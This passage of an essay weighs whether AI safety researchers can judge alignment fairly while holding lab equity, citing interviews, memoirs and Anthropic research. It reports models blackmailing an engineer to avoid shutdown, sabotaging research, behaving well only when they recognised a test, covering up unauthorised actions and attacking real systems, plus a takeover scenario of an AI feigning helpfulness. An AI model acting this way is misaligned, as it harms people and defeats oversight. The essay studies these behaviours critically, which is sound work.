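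People who stay are not necessarily calmer than people who leave. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but remained at Anthropic, and he and Carlsmith seem about as frightened as Benton and Coxon. The four appear to disagree more about where they can do some good and whether Anthropic makes the race better or worse. If so, whether someone resigned is weak evidence of how much danger they see.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) describes keeping quiet while he held a junior job at Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023. A recruiter asked him to pledge two thirds of his equity to charity, and he agreed, unsure whether the offer depended on it. Within weeks he had doubts about the alignment research. The company was training its models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and he couldn't see how that approach would work for much more powerful systems.

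He told himself to be more open-minded, because his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he liked his own grand theories too much. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. A month later he still felt the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments. He concluded that he needed to work harder and find better evidence.

Of these accounts, Vendrov's bears most directly on whether a lab can make people more hopeful about alignment, or at least quieter about their doubts. Money plays little part in it. He deferred to people he admired, which may have been a mistake or the right response to better arguments than his own. Vendrov wrote the memoir three years later, largely from memory, and warns that it leans towards emotional moments, partly because he could share those without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.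 The technical arguments he kept losing would be much more useful for judging whether he was right to defer.

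## Whether joining a lab can test the view

Vendrov couldn't win his arguments with colleagues at Anthropic, but people there could run experiments to settle some of them. Defenders of joining a lab think this matters a great deal, because people who expect practical work to succeed can find out there whether it does.

Karnofsky made this case in July 2025, in an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Wiblin said AI safety work used to mean theorizing or trying to persuade people to care, with little feedback on whether it was succeeding. Karnofsky now had a list of 39 projects that people could work on, such as training models to deceive so that researchers can practise catching them. "If you're trying to solve a problem, you'll know if you solved it," he said. He also thought that only a company competing at the frontier could do some of the most useful things,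 such as showing rivals that a safety measure is cheap enough to copy.

Insiders see unreleased models and unpublished methods that failed. The drug trials suggest how valuable it is to see the failures, since much of the sponsors' apparent advantage may have come from unpublished trials. A researcher who holds the tractability view and refuses to join a lab may be turning down the best evidence available.

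But Karnofsky also told Wiblin about a danger that this kind of feedback would miss. He said an AI that wanted to take over might do best by being as helpful and honest as possible until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. If it never misbehaved, researchers would be unlikely to find convincing evidence against it. So although a researcher can learn fairly quickly whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, they may learn much less about whether a well-behaved model would stay that way once it was powerful.

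### Which claims a job can test

A job at a lab could test whether the researcher's own work is useful there, whether the company acts on warnings, or whether alignment itself is tractable. People on both sides tend to treat these as one question.

The lab is the best place to find out whether the work is useful, because the researcher can see whether engineers adopt a method and whether the models behave better afterwards. However, a colleague might have had the same idea a month later anyway. If the work turns out to be useless, that is little evidence about the wider danger, since the researcher may be on the wrong team.

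Insiders also hear warnings that never become public, so they can judge better than outsiders whether the company acts on them. The public record is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies on behalf of AI safety. Calvin listed nine things that made him question what kind of company Anthropic is. One was that it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, which Zarkesh also criticized. Amodei replied with a list of safety measures from the same year that had cost the company money, including support for California's AI law and strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that these measures were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them.

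Zarkesh credits the company with delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, but found the bar disturbingly high for any decision that risked falling behind.

These lists can't show how often Anthropic acts on warnings, because their authors chose the examples afterwards to support a position. An employee could get better evidence by logging every request from a safety team that would take the company's time or money, along with its outcome.

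The log should include failures that nobody intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. If training punishes bad thoughts in it, the model may learn to hide them. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic noticed that a technical error had exposed some of this reasoning to the training signal for its model Claude Opus 4.6. It argues that the company should then have reworked its process to prevent a repeat. Another error of the same kind went unnoticed for a long time and affected several models. Presumably nobody at Anthropic intended this, but a company can fail to learn from a warning through carelessness as well as greed.

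None of this shows whether alignment is tractable, since a company could ignore every warning about a problem that is easy to solve or heed every warning about one that nobody can solve. A researcher who resigns in disgust at the management has learned something about how the company is run, but not about how hard alignment is. The evidence on that comes from technical results, and working at a lab mainly gives the researcher earlier access to them.

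### What a fair test needs

Researchers who want their career to count as a test of their view should record that view before they join, and preferably before they apply, because they may later misremember it. They should attach dates and probabilities to their predictions, or they can always say that the decisive result is still to come. They should also name results that would count against their view. Their predictions should be ones that a well-informed pessimist would bet against, since a result that both sides expect wouldn't favor either view.

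Naming unfavourable results in advance may even reduce the bias itself. The business students in the motorcycle case were less biased after they wrote down the weaknesses in their own side. But researchers must also be able to afford to leave, or they will find it hard to admit an unwelcome result. Somebody with no stake in the answer should judge the outcome, because people notice only part of their own bias even when they try to be accurate.

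Carlsmith meets some of these conditions unusually well. He had published his main views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. He presented the move partly as a way to get "more direct data" on whether Anthropic was the right place for him. He said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted. He would also leave if he came to think that working there was a mistake, and he thought the most likely reason would be that he could do better work elsewhere.

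Those are sensible reasons for leaving a job, but they concern whether his work is useful and how much freedom the company allows him. He named no technical result that would convince him that alignment research can't reduce the danger enough. He also didn't appoint an outside judge, although he planned to stay in touch with people who hold other views. He wrote that Anthropic might at some point have to drop out of the race unilaterally, but he didn't say under what conditions, and a reader asked him to name them.

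His decision to join didn't depend on much optimism. He already supported restraint and thought the existing plans were inadequate. If he became convinced the technical work was failing, he might reasonably stay, since a warning from inside could be worth more than another resignation. A fair test of tractability therefore needs a result that would change the researcher's mind, but that result need not make them quit.

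### Karnofsky on when to halt

In the full 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Wiblin asked Karnofsky the most popular question from Twitter, which was how capable an AI would have to be before Anthropic halted development and called on other labs to do the same. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky described what he would do if he ran an AI company and refused to name a capability threshold.

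If he had a strong enough case that a model was not trying to take over, he would see no good reason to pause, however capable it was. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in it. The difficult case is in between, when nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. He said the decision would then depend on what a pause could accomplish. Announcing one might create the political will for serious regulation or lead other companies to stop, or everyone might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on.

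There is a good case for this flexibility. Capability is a poor measure of danger, and a test that looked frightening in 2025 may look trivial two years later. A company that stopped at the wrong time could lose its influence and achieve nothing, and people might be slower to believe its next warning. Carlsmith similarly thinks Anthropic should choose carefully when to warn of danger. Karnofsky also believes that many of Anthropic's rivals don't want to slow down and would welcome its departure. Amodei has defended removing the company's unilateral commitments by saying it needs flexibility.

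The objection is that an unstated threshold can move without anyone noticing. Most real decisions will probably fall in Karnofsky's grey area, where people with large equity stakes would have to judge how worrying the evidence is and what a pause would achieve. They could always find reasons for doubt on either question. The commercial cost of stopping also grows with the company, so a pause may never seem worthwhile.

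Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wanted developers to commit to pausing if they reached dangerous capabilities before protections were ready. His answer to Wiblin is partly consistent with that, because the proposal also depended on protections, not just capability. But asking what a pause would accomplish gives a company a reason to continue even when protections aren't ready.

The case for flexibility concerns what a company should do, and it gives an individual researcher no reason to be vague about their beliefs. Karnofsky could say which results would convince him that a model was malign, or that alignment was failing, without promising a halt. He could also write down each year what he expects a pause to accomplish, so that others could see whether his answer always favoured continuing.

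### A sample pre-registration

Scientists often register a study's predictions and methods before collecting data so that they can't adjust them afterwards. Anthropic does something similar with some of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, to develop an internal method for finding ways past the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who earn rewards for doing the same. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of success, described the comparison that would determine whether it had met the goal, and announced in October that it had. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a forecast of "moderate confidence" can't be scored.

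A new recruit could publish a more demanding statement. The details below are invented.

> I start work on 1 February 2027, on a team that trains models not to deceive people. I wrote the estimates below before I applied and have not changed them. I put the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity by 2050 at 30% if the labs carry on as they are, and at 12% if they take the precautions in the attached list. If my second figure ever passes 20%, I will say publicly that I no longer think the risk is tractable. I also make three predictions about the company. The first, which I put at 70%, is that by 31 December 2027 it will have used a method I helped develop in a released model. The second, at 60%, is that by 31 December 2028 it will have agreed to at least half of the delays of two weeks or more that its safety teams request in writing. If they request fewer than four, this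 prediction doesn't count. The third depends on new deception tests that outside testers will write in December 2028 and keep secret. I put the chance at 60% that the company's strongest model will deceive people less than a tenth as often as it did before its safety training, and a pessimist whose judgment I respect puts it at 25%. The testers will also check whether the model behaved well only because it recognized a test. If two successive models improve on the company's own tests but not on new ones, I will count that against my view. I will resign if the company stops me from publishing these results. If the third prediction fails, I may stay, but I will report the failure within 30 days. I have enough savings to live for a year without pay. Two people with no shares in any AI company will score the predictions, and one of them expects me to be wrong. The company may remove confidential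 details from their report but may not change the scores.

The pessimist's forecast is included so that the alignment prediction can help distinguish between the two views. Suppose a reader thinks the recruit and the pessimist are equally likely to be right about tractability, and treats each one's forecast as the probability of success if that person is right. The reader's confidence in the recruit's view should then rise from 50% to about 71% if the prediction comes true, or fall to about 35% if it fails.

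Publishing a statement like this gives the recruit another public position to defend, which is one reason to leave the scoring to somebody else. The company would have to agree to the statement, and might refuse. One recruit's three predictions would prove very little, because a good forecaster could get them wrong through bad luck, but statements from 50 recruits would be much more informative. A recruit could meet every condition and still learn nothing about AI far more capable than the model under test in 2028.

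### Two results from Anthropic staff

Outsiders can already examine the technical results that labs publish, without waiting for such statements. Two results that Anthropic published in 2026 support different conclusions.

The encouraging result comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured how often one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4, resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in such dilemmas. The average rate across the three behaviours was 22%.

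They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also had the AI reason about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this training lowered it to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These looked much less like the test, but they worked as well as the largest set of examples while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

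The results suggest that ordinary training can give a model good behaviour that carries over to unfamiliar situations, as a moderate would hope. A reader can follow the comparisons without knowing how many shares the researchers own, and other groups can try the method on freely available models. But the reader has to trust that Kutasov and colleagues did not leave out experiments that went badly.

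Some of the reported findings are embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes them easier to believe. The company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. The model then blackmailed almost nobody in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Its good scores had another problem. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, suppressed its internal representation of being tested, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

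This is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which describes Claude working alone to improve models on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure. Claude found fixes for all ten that didn't make the models less capable. That is impressive, but it matters more how the fixed models behave on tests Claude wasn't optimizing for. Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

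*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, gives less encouraging evidence. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand completely how AI models work, but it now focuses mainly on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the team needs to find out why. The models' written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to their behavior, because they can solve more problems without it. Lindsey also says the team needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models, which suggests that researchers can't yet predict this well from results like Kutasov's.

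The new work is more useful now, which is a reasonable basis for a team to change priorities, so the change doesn't prove that the old goal was impossible. But interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), so the reasons probably aren't specific to one company. If people can't expect to fully understand these systems soon, a moderate has one fewer way to control them.

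Both results concern today's models, which limits how much either should change anyone's mind. Suppose a result like Kutasov's had an 80% chance of occurring if aligning far more capable AI is tractable, and a 60% chance if it isn't. It would then raise a reader's probability of tractability from 50% to 57%. If the figures for Lindsey's update are 50% and 70%, the two results together would leave the reader at about 49%. These numbers are invented, but a reader can argue for different ones without referring to anyone's financial interests.

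The researchers seem to see the limits too. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI is "still an unsolved problem". Hubinger, one of those colleagues, had already written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

### Which remedies reach which bias

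When a researcher discloses a stake, other people still have to guess how much to discount the researcher's claims, so critics often ask for stronger measures. Each of these measures addresses only some of the ways a job can bias a researcher or mislead the public.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in cash, not equity | The interest in a high share price | Fear of losing the salary; colleagues, status and identity |
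| Selling shares | The same interest, for shares already sold | Unvested shares and future grants |
| Binding donation pledges | The prospect of personal wealth from the pledged shares | The wish for a high price, now on the charity's behalf |
| Recusal | The researcher's influence over a particular decision | The researcher's beliefs, and the interests of whoever decides instead |
| Outside evaluators inside labs | Selective reporting, and staff judging their own work | Hiring, and the evaluators' dependence on the lab for access |

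Paying researchers entirely in cash is the simplest way to avoid giving them a financial stake in the share price. Selling shares after receiving them is slower, because employees may have to wait for permission and keep receiving new shares in the meantime. But if the experiments on assigned roles are a good guide, a researcher paid only in cash could still be substantially biased in favour of the employer.

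Recusal works if somebody without shares can take over the decision. At a company where nearly every employee has equity, asking one shareholder to step aside usually passes the decision to another. Recusal is more practical for a few important questions, such as whether to release a model. A lab could refer those to disinterested board members or to outsiders.

Outside evaluators are the closest thing to the independent judge that a fair test requires. They can't correct a researcher's private beliefs, but they can report the tests the lab would rather leave out. They need the right to publish without the lab's approval, and the lab should not be able to remove them for an unwelcome finding. Evaluators who work inside the lab for years may make friends there and start to think like the staff, so rotating them would help.

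The strongest objection to refusing equity to protect one's judgment is that it gives up a great deal of money for charity. According to one Anthropic employee, the company's donation match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later employee's. With the three-for-one match, an early employee with $10 million in shares could send $20 million to charity and keep $5 million. Carlsmith, who has accepted equity for now, thinks many people who care about doing good should be glad that various Anthropic employees didn't refuse theirs, depending on how much those employees give and to whom.

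For an engineer with no say over safety decisions, the donation is probably worth more than the small gain in impartiality. The comparison is much harder for someone who helps decide whether a dangerous model is ready for release, because even a slight bias could affect very many people. A lab could ease this trade-off by promising the charity a fixed sum in cash. The researcher would then have no reason to want a high share price for the charity's sake, although the charity wouldn't benefit if the shares rose.

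The donations could also create a new conflict of interest. If they go to AI safety organizations, including those that evaluate the labs, those evaluators will come to depend on the value of Anthropic's shares. To stay independent, they would need to turn the money down or receive it through a fund that gives donors no say and doesn't hold the stock.

None of these remedies changes whom the labs hire. A lab that recruited only optimists, paid them in cash and gave outside evaluators access would still mostly investigate the methods that optimists find promising. To address that bias, it would have to employ some researchers who doubt that alignment will work and give them the computing power to look for evidence that they are right.
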